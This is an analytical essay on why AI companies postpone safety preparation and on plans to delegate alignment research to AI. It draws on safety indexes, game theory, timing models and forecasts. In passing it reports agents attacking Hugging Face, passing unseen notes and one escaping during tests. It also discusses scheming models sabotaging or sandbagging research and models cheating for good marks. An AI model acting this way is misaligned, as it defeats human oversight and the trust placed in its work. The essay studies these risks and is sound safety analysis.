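Public evidence doesn't show that the same process has occurred at an AI company. Showing that would require evidence that staff noticed something abnormal, found a reason to accept it and then used it as the standard for accepting something worse. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says models inside AI companies may not have been through much safety testing and may run without internal safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards were "intentionally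 not enabled" in the test during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has said its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

Turning off safeguards for a test can be sensible, because nobody can measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. The practice would become normalisation if staff extended the exception to riskier settings because nothing had gone wrong so far. Chan suggested that missing safeguards might have contributed to some incidents but did not identify any such incident.

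OpenAI's agents had also passed notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face attack, according to Gioino. If nobody saw the notes, this was a failure of monitoring, since people cannot get used to something they haven't noticed. When another agent escaped in September, OpenAI paused training rather than treating the escape as routine. Vaughan's theory is mainly useful here as a warning about what to look for in internal records.

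### Predictable surprises

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who both taught at Harvard Business School, used the term "predictable surprise" for a disaster that catches people out even though they had the information to expect it. The main examples in *Predictable Surprises* (2004) are the weak airline security before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the conflicts of interest among auditors before the energy company Enron collapsed. Leaders know that such a problem exists and is getting worse, but fixing it costs money now, nobody sees the disaster that was prevented, and a small group often gains from leaving things as they are.

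Prevention can be divided into three stages: recognising a threat, giving it priority and mobilising people to deal with it. An organisation can fail at any stage. Some failures come from individual bias. Others occur because different departments each hold only part of the information, or because people who profit from delay lobby for it.

After a disaster, people too readily call it a predictable surprise, because they find the warning that was right without looking for the many that were wrong. An AI disaster hasn't happened, and prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng have argued that fears of one are overblown. The leading companies have nevertheless largely recognised the threat, as their leaders' signatures on the employees' statement show. If a predictable surprise is developing, the failure is more likely to be in prioritising the problem or mobilising people than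 in recognising it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest attempt to judge whether companies have acted. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The companies scored worst on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival or its control over AI.

| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
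|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The best existential safety grade was a D+, although the accompanying summary says only that no company "exceeds C-". The reviewers credited some constructive attempts, including Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but judged these attempts "entirely inadequate".

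The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and it chose the indicators and the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, so some low grades may partly reflect what the companies kept private. The French company Mistral objected that the method penalises firms that release their models for anyone to inspect and modify. A panel with different priorities might well have ranked the companies differently.

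The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's increase in safety work, so the index is already somewhat out of date. Its low marks for existential safety are still hard to dismiss as an advocate's opinion, because OpenAI itself has admitted that alignment is unsolved. The grades are less useful for explaining the delay, because a D+ could result from misplaced priorities or from years of sincere effort on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

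Bazerman and Watkins would also ask whether warnings reach the people who can act on them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They said the company had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it agreed with their safety recommendations.

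The public record does not settle who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues that the uncertainty matters in itself. A company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it, so colleagues can't rely on the denial when they decide whether to raise a concern. OpenAI's earlier exit agreements give them another reason for caution. Until 2024, these allowed the company to take back departing employees' equity if they criticised it. According to Kahn, Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

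If employees do become more reluctant to give bad news, the dismissals would fit Bazerman and Watkins's account of information that isn't passed on. They would also fit Vaughan's account, because when engineers keep quiet about an anomaly, others can more easily treat it as normal.

### Competition between companies

A company can recognise a danger and give it priority, yet still put off preparing because doing so alone would leave it behind its competitors. Suppose two equally capable companies each choose whether to prepare carefully or rush. The made-up numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with company A's result first.

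| | B prepares | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A prepares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one more point by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3.

The result depends on the payoffs. Rushing would no longer always be the better choice if customers paid more for a safer product, or if both companies rushing made a catastrophe so likely that each would do better to prepare even while the other rushed. Some preparation also barely slows a company down, so the dilemma applies best to measures that use scarce chips or delay a model.

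*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can move faster by taking less care. The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams. It can also rise when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that sees a rival close by has more reason to cut corners. A related result in March's 1991 paper is that an erratic performer can win more often than a reliable one with a slightly better average when there are many competitors and only first place is worth much.

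The strongest evidence that competition affects preparation comes from the companies' own rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some of the revised policies depend on what competitors do. The reviewers described this as moving the goalposts, and one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

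The published reasons are more qualified than that. Under OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework says that safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

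When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it argued that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This may be true, but a company that simply wanted to keep going would make the same argument, and every company can make it about the others.

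The companies' separate defence is that they drew some of the early limits badly. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, before anyone had much experience testing for dangerous capabilities. It later found that a model could test as too capable for the company to rule out a danger, but not clearly capable of causing one. A rule that requires a pause at an unclear point may stop harmless work or let dangerous work continue.

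In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A later OpenAI post, described by Fortune (2025), suggested that such fears had proved excessive and had come partly from an expectation that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. The harmless outcome doesn't settle the argument, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

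The Future of Life Institute found that the companies' newer frameworks were fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds or clear decision-making authority. A company that drew a limit badly has good reason to redraw it, but much weaker reason to make its response depend on competitors, because a rival's behaviour has no bearing on whether a test measured the danger correctly. Experience with poor tests may therefore explain why companies rewrote their limits, while competition better explains why they dropped promises to stop even if competitors did not. Normalisation of deviance fits less well, since the companies changed these rules openly and argued for the changes.

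Competition also helps to explain why Superalignment struggled to get chips, because OpenAI could not use those chips to train or sell a model. It explains much less about the Mission Alignment team, because paying its seven members cannot have affected OpenAI's competitive position. It also does not explain why a company would change the leadership of its catastrophic-risk work so often. An agreement between rivals could make it safer for each of them to slow down, but they could still fail to use the extra time to prepare.

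## When waiting is reasonable and when it is costly

Companies sometimes have a good reason to postpone work, because people who do it later may know more and have better tools. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, weighed this against the reasons for starting early in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years later, and parts of his argument lead to different conclusions if automated AI research is only two years away.

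### How timing changes the value of work

A distant danger is hard to see clearly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. Ord therefore thought that research on a specific problem in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

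Other work loses value with delay. The sooner researchers discover that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort they waste, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruitment adds to the labour available later, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in stages, with each finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure about this last reason for starting early, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough.

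Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on setting direction and building capacity, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or draw more people into the field.

A shorter timeline changes that advice. If recruitment grows a field by 20% a year, one hour's work becomes about 95 hours after 25 years (1.2²⁵), but only 1.44 hours after two. Nearsightedness also matters less once researchers can study agents that already do part of the work in question. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2028 could therefore accept Ord's reasoning and still conclude that most people should do direct safety work now.

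In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could easily be more than a decade away. He still wanted people to start preparing now, with a mix of work that would be useful whether AGI arrived the next year or after 2040.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do direct work early. If AI arrives soon, only people already in the field can prepare for it, whereas many others will have time to help if it arrives later. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour of work therefore adds more to that chance if AI arrives soon, because less work will be done in total.

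Cotton-Barratt compared an hour spent preparing for AI within 20 years with an hour spent preparing for AI in the 50 years after that. The inputs were guesses by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median guesses, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, current work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and it would receive a tenth as much effort in total:

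0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

By this calculation, an hour spent on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as an hour spent on the later one. A second calculation assumed that work done today attracts more work in future, which raises the value of working on the later scenario because the field has more time to grow. The result was 0.66, so an hour on the later scenario was worth about one and a half times as much as an hour on the early one.

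Only five to eight people supplied each guess, and their answers varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the difference in total effort. Many people would also no longer accept the relative likelihood of 0.22. Someone who now thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, but keeps the other median guesses, gets 15 from the first calculation and 3 from the second, so both favour work on early arrival.

### The case for leaving most of the work to crunch time

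A stronger argument for waiting holds even if transformative AI is close. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes some safety researchers' view that most of the important work will happen at crunch time and most current work is marginal. AI that can run a whole research programme without people does not exist yet, so experiments on today's models can only study a substitute. A technique that stops a current agent from sabotaging a test might fail on a model that is better at recognising tests. Once the more capable model exists, researchers can check their safeguards on the system they are worried about, with much more AI labour available.

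People who accept all of this can still run experiments now as practice. Early experiments produce reusable tools, show which researchers are good at what, and suggest which techniques to try first. If researchers' time is extremely scarce at crunch time, working for months now to save days then may be worthwhile. But people may trust the early results too much. A team that enters crunch time confident in a false understanding of how models behave could be worse off than a team that knows it doesn't understand them.

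The value of early research also depends on how it combines with later AI labour. Suppose people do 10 units of research now and AI does 1,000 units later. If the two simply add up, the early work increases the total by 1%. But if only 20% of the AI's research would be useful without guidance, and what people learn now raises that to 30%, the early work increases the useful total by 50%, from 200 units to 300. Anthropic's April experiment was closer to the second case, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

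Steven Byrnes's *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023) gives the main objections to leaving safety work until the end. Byrnes agrees that some of it has to wait, since nobody can check a program for bugs before it exists. But researchers at that stage will be under severe pressure, because a less careful developer may be close behind. Hiring ten times as many people won't make the work go ten times faster, and many of the new hires will need training. Conceptual research may take years, and persuading others of the results may take years more. Researchers might also discover that the whole design is unsafe and have no time left to build another.

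AI has already weakened part of this argument. In April, Claude cleared a backlog of software faults at Anthropic that would probably have taken a person years. That example is less relevant to work that is slow because people have to agree, or because a company has to abandon a design it has already paid for. Whether future AI can do the safety research itself is a separate question.

### A simple rule for deciding

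The following rule is only an illustration, but it shows which facts matter. Let *p* be the chance that automation arrives before a late start could finish, *C* the cost of preparing, *r* the share of early work that keeps its value, and *B* the harm that the preparation would avoid. If automation arrives early, the company that prepared is better off by *B* − *C*. If it arrives later, a company that waited still has time to do the work, so the one that started early has wasted only (1 − *r*)*C*. Preparing now is the better choice if

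*p*(*B* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*C*

With *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *C* = 10, the right-hand side is 4, so *B* must exceed 30. If 90% of the early work keeps its value, *B* need only exceed 14. The table gives the threshold for other values of *p* and *r*, with *C* at 10.

| Chance that a late start is too late (*p*) | 10% of early work keeps its value | 50% keeps its value | 90% keeps its value |
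|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 181 | 105 | 29 |
| 20% | 46 | 30 | 14 |
| 50% | 19 | 15 | 11 |

People who disagree about timelines can therefore agree that durable work is worth starting. Someone who puts *p* at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% would both start a project with *r* at 0.9 and *B* at 40. They would disagree about starting a project that avoids the same harm but mostly has to be redone for each new model.

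Ord's point about growth means *r* can exceed 1. If training one researcher now saves the cost of training two later, the right-hand side becomes negative, and starting early is worthwhile even if *B* is no larger than *C*. If early experiments make people overconfident, *r* can fall below zero.

The rule is easy to misuse by setting *B* to the full loss from a catastrophe, which can justify almost any expense. *B* is the harm that one project would avoid, and most projects would make only a small difference to the chance of a catastrophe. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a loss of 20,000 has a *B* of 20. At *p* = 0.2, that is enough if 90% of the work lasts but not if half does.

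A company that waits can also decide again next quarter, when it may know more. The rule doesn't account for this benefit, which is a fair reason for a short delay if the company knows what it expects to learn. Otherwise it may keep putting the work off, like the researcher with present bias.

### Lead time

The same delay can be harmless for one task and disastrous for another. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build a more secure data centre. If it starts in January 2027, it will finish in July 2028. If it waits a year, it will finish in July 2029. Suppose it also estimates a 30% chance that AI research will be automated by July 2028 and a 50% chance by July 2029.

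Waiting raises the chance of being too late from 30% to 50%, so starting now makes the difference in only 20% of cases. In another 30%, automation arrives before the project is finished, even if it starts now. The simple rule leaves out those cases. With *p* at 0.5, *r* at 0.5 and *C* at 10, it favors starting now if *B* is above 15. Including those cases raises the threshold to 37.5, assuming that a company that waits spends nothing if automation arrives first. A short timeline can therefore weaken the case for a slow project if much of the danger will come before the project is ready.

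If another task takes three months, the company can put it off until it sees a warning sign, as long as the sign appears at least three months before the work is needed. For the data centre, the sign would have to appear 18 months before, and few measurements of AI progress give reliable warning that early. Faster AI research makes the problem worse because it does little to speed up construction, hiring or legislation. If AI progress doubles in speed, models improve as much during 18 months of construction as they used to in three years.

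The company can often split a slow project into stages instead of making an all-or-nothing choice. It could design the data centre and get planning permission now, which is relatively cheap, and decide on construction later. If those steps take eight of the 18 months, completing them early cuts the remaining lead time to ten months and leaves most of the money unspent.

Some preparations may take too long to finish before they are needed, no matter how early they start. A researcher writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog thinks it could easily take many years to find a definitive way to tell whether a model is aligned, and that developers can't count on waiting that long before they use early general AI. If so, starting earlier would help, but developers would also need less complete safeguards that they can finish in time.

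### Problems to leave to an aligned superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, think that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. They argue that if alignment fails, no other preparation will matter, and if it succeeds, the AI can solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand has limited value now. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later because they expect it to arrive late, but they want a few people to build up expertise.

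Their main objection to waiting is that some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, the group would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Other problems can be influenced well before they arise. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and point out that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Officials and chief executives typically hold their posts for years too, so those in office when an intelligence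 explosion begins may still be in charge as it unfolds.

Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share.

The weak point in this last argument is enforcement. A country that gained a decisive lead could break its promise, and the other country would know this when it signed. An early agreement would need a way to bind the winner, such as shared control of AI chips, that was in place before either side was far ahead.

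The space treaty also makes the argument from precedent look stronger than it is, because early rules that last are easier to remember than those that don't. Several AI companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause within a few years of making them. A lasting precedent can also do harm if the people who set it misunderstood the technology. The nearsightedness Ord describes therefore applies to laws as much as to research, which is a reason to prefer early rules that specify who must decide and when to review the decision over rules that fix technical details.

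Time lags are the most convincing of these reasons, because they don't depend on predicting exactly what the technology will look like. A minister who has never used an AI adviser will need time to learn when to trust one, whatever the adviser can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that early work can make AI useful sooner, for example by collecting data or removing rules that stop officials from using it. They argue that gaining even a few months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

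None of this shows that research is the best way to prepare. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) challenges people who work on the problems that would remain after alignment to explain why research would solve them in time. It lists alternatives, including pausing frontier development, and building human-level AI assistants first and then using them on the remaining problems. These alternatives would also need preparation, so the objection is more a reason to reconsider which work to start than a reason to wait.

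### The costs of preparing too early

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, weighs the case for planning around short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, developers may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that planned for short timelines will have paid early for trained staff and ways of testing AI, but these will have been useful in the meantime.

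Acting early also has downsides, though they are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative scenario can't go to present problems. Premature regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and hinder the release of open models and defensive uses of AI. It may also discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the argument that acting too late is worse than acting too early could justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

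Most of these drawbacks come from regulation, so they are a weak reason for a company to delay training its staff or building its own tests. The main drawback of those preparations is that they take people away from other work, which may include safety work on current models. Waiting also has hidden drawbacks, because the accidents that good safeguards prevent are just as hard to count.

People who prepare for transformative AI to arrive by a certain date can also lose credibility if it doesn't. Cotton-Barratt worried that if safety researchers seemed confident that AI was coming soon and it didn't, they would find it harder to get attention for the more likely scenario in which it came later. But he thought people were probably already doing too little work on early arrival because they feared looking silly. It is also hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a danger that, in hindsight,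 will probably seem never to have been close.

Putting too much weight on short timelines can also lead people to abandon good long projects. A five-year project with a 20% chance of finishing too late keeps 80% of its expected value, other things being equal. Replacing it with a quicker project makes sense only if the quicker one has a higher expected value than that.

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful on any timeline, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only on some. They would base security measures on the shorter plausible timelines and on what models can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments would have to build the benefit and retraining systems beforehand, since that takes years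 of legislation and administration. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of these preparations won't be ready on the shortest credible timelines, and conclude that people should start now on whatever they can finish quickly.

They also recommend triggers for reconsidering a long timeline. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, which Claude Opus 4.7 has arguably done on the MirrorCode benchmark. Another is the substantial automation of more than half of AI research, which is close to a threshold that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for declaring that an intelligence explosion has begun. Anthropic's figures for August put the company well below that threshold if AI has to lead the work, but far above it if AI only has to collaborate.

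Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, because their meaning is disputed and the right response depends on circumstances. They note that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. That record is also a reason to distrust a plan to wait and reassess later. A company that hasn't decided beforehand what would count as reaching the threshold can keep finding reasons to say it hasn't been reached.

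## The plan to leave safety work to future AI systems

For alignment, a plan to delegate safety work to AI goes roughly as follows.

1. AI models become good enough at research to speed up the development of new models considerably.
2. The company notices this and moves much of its AI labour, meaning the work its models can do on the chips it has, from making models more capable to making them safe.
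3. Together with human researchers, the models find ways to align and control the next generation, and to check that these ways work.
4. The next generation, which is more capable, does the same for the one after it.

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of leaving safety work to future AI systems. Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024 at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving.

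### Why its supporters favour it

Supporters mainly argue that time is short. If AI makes capability research many times faster while safety research still moves at human speed, safety research will fall behind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this argument in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He argues that making superintelligence safe could take an enormous amount of work, and that it would be unwise to count on alignment being easy or on the world agreeing to a long pause. AI labour might keep up with capability research when human labour couldn't.

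Carlsmith's immediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he borrows from Jan Leike for AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, and it may be a good deal easier. People could then let these systems carry on the research, check the work as it came out and intervene when they found a problem.

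This argument shows only that the halfway point is no harder to reach than the end. If most of the difficulty lies in building an AI researcher that people can trust, its help afterwards won't save much work. Carlsmith doubts that most of the difficulty lies there, but accepts that others may disagree.

Cotra also points out that cars helped both criminals and the police, and that computers made both hacking and its automatic detection possible. She is fairly optimistic about using AI in the same way, though society had much longer to adapt to cars than the year or so it might have for AI. She would combine the plan with slowing down. Given a clear warning that an intelligence explosion was about to begin, she would want to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more, in large part to allow more time for using AI on safety work.

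### What has to go right

The plan depends on a period when AI can transform safety research but is not yet too powerful to control. Cotra thinks this period must last at least six months to a year without a deliberate slowdown, and that people must notice it coming. If a model could become vastly superhuman within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, nobody would have time to redirect effort to safety research.

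The order in which AI acquires skills also matters. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which models are brilliant at AI R&D and poor at everything else, including safety research. A company might then know for months that crunch time had begun and still have no AI that could help. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such narrow models would not be very dangerous. Cotra replied that they might still stumble on a design for a dangerous successor.

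She expects a milder version of this problem. Much technical safety work resembles the machine-learning research that AI already speeds up, so early models should be useful for it. They may be much worse at moral philosophy, negotiation or policy design. By crunch time, however, models will by definition be good at AI R&D, so a company could have them work on filling the gaps in their own skills.

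Cotra guesses that the most likely failure is simply that companies won't redirect their AI labour to safety work. They say that AI will do this work, but they don't say what share of their AI labour will go to it, and competition will be most intense just when they are supposed to make the switch. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of 100 on safety, which could be more than its human safety staff but would be only 0.1% of the total. Large companies also find it hard to change direction suddenly, so Cotra would like them to increase safety's share gradually beforehand.

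In one July week, safety work used about 12% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI-driven research. That is a much higher share than in Cotra's example, but it is not a commitment. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give safety a share of its computing power, and by most accounts it didn't. Companies already employ thousands of human researchers and engineers, and assign only a small minority of them to safety. It isn't obvious why they would assign human-level AI differently.

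One possible reply is that companies wouldn't need to give safety a larger share of their research effort, because a constant share keeps safety and capability work in proportion if AI speeds up both equally. But if AI speeds up capability work more, safety's share has to rise to maintain that proportion. Suppose a company gives safety 6% of its research effort, and AI then makes capability work 10 times as productive but safety work only 3 times. The company would have to raise safety's share to about 17.5%.

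### Which research AI will speed up first

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tried to forecast which areas of AI research would be the first to progress ten times as fast as they do today because of AI. Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research, each from 1 to 10 on seven features that make research easier to speed up.

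Wehner gave the most weight to how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked, and to how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power, since extra AI researchers achieve little if they are all waiting for chips. Wehner gave less weight to whether the work is mostly engineering or insight, how long the tasks are, how much companies want the results, whether a hostile AI would have reason to sabotage the work, and how much training data exists. The scores combine Wehner's judgement with ratings from three chatbots, which counted for less.

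| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
| AI control (preventing harm from models that may be misaligned) | 5.78 | Cheaper training and running of models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (studying models' inner workings) | 5.53 | Generating and selecting training data | 6.22 |
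| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge AI's work) | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better algorithms for initial training | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

Wehner concludes that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. In one illustrative scenario, capabilities advance as much in 2030 as they did in the previous decade, but alignment research, which is short of insights and clear feedback, doesn't speed up much until 2032.

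The forecast took about a week, and Wehner asks readers to take it lightly. It predicts an order without dates, so the gap between the averages could correspond to a month or to several years. It is also sensitive to the weights. Capability research has much better feedback, but safety research needs much less computing power, and these two features, the most important ones, nearly cancel out. With Wehner's scores, slightly more than doubling the weight on computing power would close the gap, and giving feedback no weight would almost close it.

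Wehner also accepted a reader's point that some research benefits from a large quantity of mediocre work. This feature favours generating training data, but also AI control and probably tests for dangerous capabilities. The model leaves out other factors that might change the order, such as how easily many agents can divide the work and where people would still slow it down.

Wehner's emphasis on feedback fits one safety researcher's account in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. The researcher's experiments on toy models took less than an hour and produced fairly concrete results. After a switch to real models, runs took more than three hours and the results were harder to interpret. The researcher now thinks that 6 to 12 months of better tools might bring a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times compared with a year earlier, which is less than they had expected two months before.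 This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that speed-ups on small, tidy problems may shrink when the same research moves to the models people are worried about.

### How much time the plan could gain

Even when AI can do safety research, a company can't use all the extra labour at once. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, allowed for this in an estimate quoted in *Automating AI Safety*. In what he calls a quite optimistic case, AI makes work 3 times faster for one year and 10 times faster for another, but half the benefit is lost to delays in integrating AI, precautions and the particular difficulty of speeding up safety work. This leaves about six additional effective years, each equal to what researchers would achieve in a year at normal speed.

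At full speed, the two years produce 3 + 10 = 13 years' worth of work. Without AI they would have produced 2, so the gain is 11. Halving the gain leaves 5.5 and halving the whole 13 leaves 6.5, so the answer is about six either way.

Most of the gain comes from the second year. If that year were cut short after three months, perhaps because the models had become too dangerous to use, the gain before losses would be 2 + (9 × 0.25) = 4.25 years, or only about two years if half were lost. A company that spent those three months deciding how to reorganise would gain even less. *Automating AI Safety* gives this as a reason to build the necessary infrastructure early.

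Capability research would also be speeding up. If it had the same two years without the losses, it would advance by 13 effective years while safety research advanced by 7.5. Safety researchers would have achieved far more than they could have without AI, but they would be further behind capability research than when they started.

How bad that is depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If a fixed amount of research would solve it, six extra years could be enough. But if each more capable generation of AI brings new problems, the gap is what matters, and it grows in this example. Greenblatt's figure therefore can't show whether the plan would work, even if every number in it is right.

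### Checking alignment research

Even if AI produces several years' worth of alignment research, someone still has to tell the good work from the bad. People also need to do this before AI can produce that much, because developers improve a model by rewarding good work and correcting bad work. Carlsmith thinks some alignment research is especially hard to judge, and he sorts research by how people can judge it.

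A lot of capability research aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Physicists and biologists usually have no single number to improve, but they can test predictions by experiment, and mathematicians can check proofs. These fields have a good record of reaching agreement. Philosophers and people who speculate about the distant future mostly have to think and argue, and they often still disagree afterward.

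Some alignment research has a measurable target, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks. Other work, such as finding out why it cheats, is ordinary experimental science. But deciding which future threats matter most, or whether the evidence shows that a model is safe to use, is largely what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. Experts already disagree about which human work of this kind is any good, so it isn't clear whose judgement should guide the AI.

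Leaving safety work to AI can go wrong even if the AI has no hidden aims. A model might learn to flatter its reviewers' assumptions or cheat to get good marks, or the reviewers might not know how to judge its work. Scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers to gain power, would be worse. A scheming model could plant errors that reviewers were unlikely to find, or hold back its best ideas. Reviewers might notice that the research was disappointing without realising that the model could have done better.

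Carlsmith still thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, for several reasons:

- The AI only has to match the best human experts, and people can already judge experts' work to some extent. Judging a superintelligence's research would be much harder.
- Reaching that level may mostly take more of the experimental work that researchers already do, without major conceptual advances.
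- AI that can do experimental work could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging the rest, such as having AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, or looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.
- Companies need to solve similar problems to sell AI for medical research or business strategy, so they have a commercial reason to work on them.

The commercial argument is the weakest of these, and Carlsmith himself sees its limits. A company may automate AI research before it automates biology, in which case the solutions could arrive too late. The stakes also differ, because a firm that follows a bad business strategy loses money and can try another.

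The proposal to use experiments to improve judgement is more promising, but it is hard to apply to conceptual alignment. Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether debate helps people reach the right answer, and conceptual alignment has few such questions. They can test a method on other questions and hope that it also works for conceptual alignment. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty and replies that automated researchers could also help invent better tests.

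Human expertise would still matter in the meantime. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares human experts at crunch time to managers whose graduate students are AIs, and who get useful work from them only to the extent that they can direct and judge it. On this view, a company that delegates the research still needs people who understand it, and they will learn much of what they know by first doing research themselves.

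If models might be scheming, Carlsmith would prefer to use ones that aren't, or to detect and prevent the scheming. As a frightening last resort, people could use scheming models for work that humans can check thoroughly, and then use the results to build trustworthy models. This would be safer for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research.

### What AI research has achieved so far

AI's clearest success of 2026 came where results were easiest to check. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Pistillo and colleagues calculate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody had to read them all, because a computer could verify the proof. Few alignment questions have answers that a computer can verify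 this way.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents a score to improve in its April experiment, the best-known result in automated alignment research. The score was an incomplete guide to success, since the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

AI can fall well short on a research task even when it can measure its progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both could measure their progress, so they seem to have lacked good ideas more than good feedback. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

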